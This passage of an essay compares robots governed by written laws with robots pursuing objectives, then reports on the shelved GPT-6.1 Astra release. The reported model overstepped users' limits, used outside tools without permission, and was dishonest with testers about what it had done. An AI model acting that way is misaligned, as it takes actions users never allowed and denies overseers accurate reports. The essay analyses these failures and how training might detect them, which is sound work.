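If a robot were certain to do what the laws require in every situation, its patients would be no worse off if it did not contain the laws. But nobody can test every situation, and what is inside the robot is evidence of how it will behave in the untested ones.

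A written rule is useful evidence because people can read it. An inspector can check it before the robot leaves the factory. A user who reads the softbot's constraint can see that it protects a file's existence but not its contents, and can ask for a better one. After an accident, an investigator can cite the rule and show that the robot broke it. These uses all assume that the rule guides the robot, which is fairly easy to establish in a short program and much harder in a language model.

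A robot can also do something terrible while following a rule. The robots of Solaria contain the First Law and act on it, but they kill people with the wrong accent because their definition of a human being is bad. A robot that contained no laws and kept everyone's options open would have behaved better on Solaria, provided that its designers had taught it to recognise everyone there as a person.

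An objective has no wording for a clever speaker to exploit. Nobody can persuade the robot that a broken leg isn't "harm", because the argument doesn't change how many cells the victim can reach. Somebody could still use false information to make the robot's forward model predict, for instance, that the leg will not break. The designer's choices of time horizon, sensors and whom to count can also produce bad behaviour, and those choices are harder to read than a law written in words.

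A robot pursuing an objective can therefore stop conforming to the laws without anyone noticing. When an eighth person joins the team in the worker example, the robot's program doesn't change. The robot continues to increase the same quantity, and it lets the worker die without breaking any rule in its program. Its developers would find this out beforehand only if they had checked its behaviour against the laws in a team of that size.

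### A model that finished its tasks

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of its language model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company withheld the model because it had improved in one respect and become worse in another. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

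According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* account, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within users' limits. It could carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe.

Someone who judged the model only by how many tasks it completed might have thought it more obedient than its predecessor. Its record would have fitted both "it does what users ask" and "it finishes the task, regardless of what the user has allowed". These descriptions differ only when the model cannot finish without exceeding its authority, which is where OpenAI found the problem. Jain told the *Journal* that it is difficult to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

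The model in this case was given its limits as instructions, so its trouble did not come from having only an objective. A user can state a rule without the rule guiding what the model does. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out whether the rule guides it, either. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model was not honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done.

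OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and, according to Engadget, to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This training has the same difficulty as Wittgenstein's teacher, who could correct only what the pupil had written so far. A model that respects a user's limits everywhere would earn the same reward as one that respects them only in situations like those in its training. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to give the next version unfamiliar tasks in which the easiest way to finish is to do something the user has not allowed.
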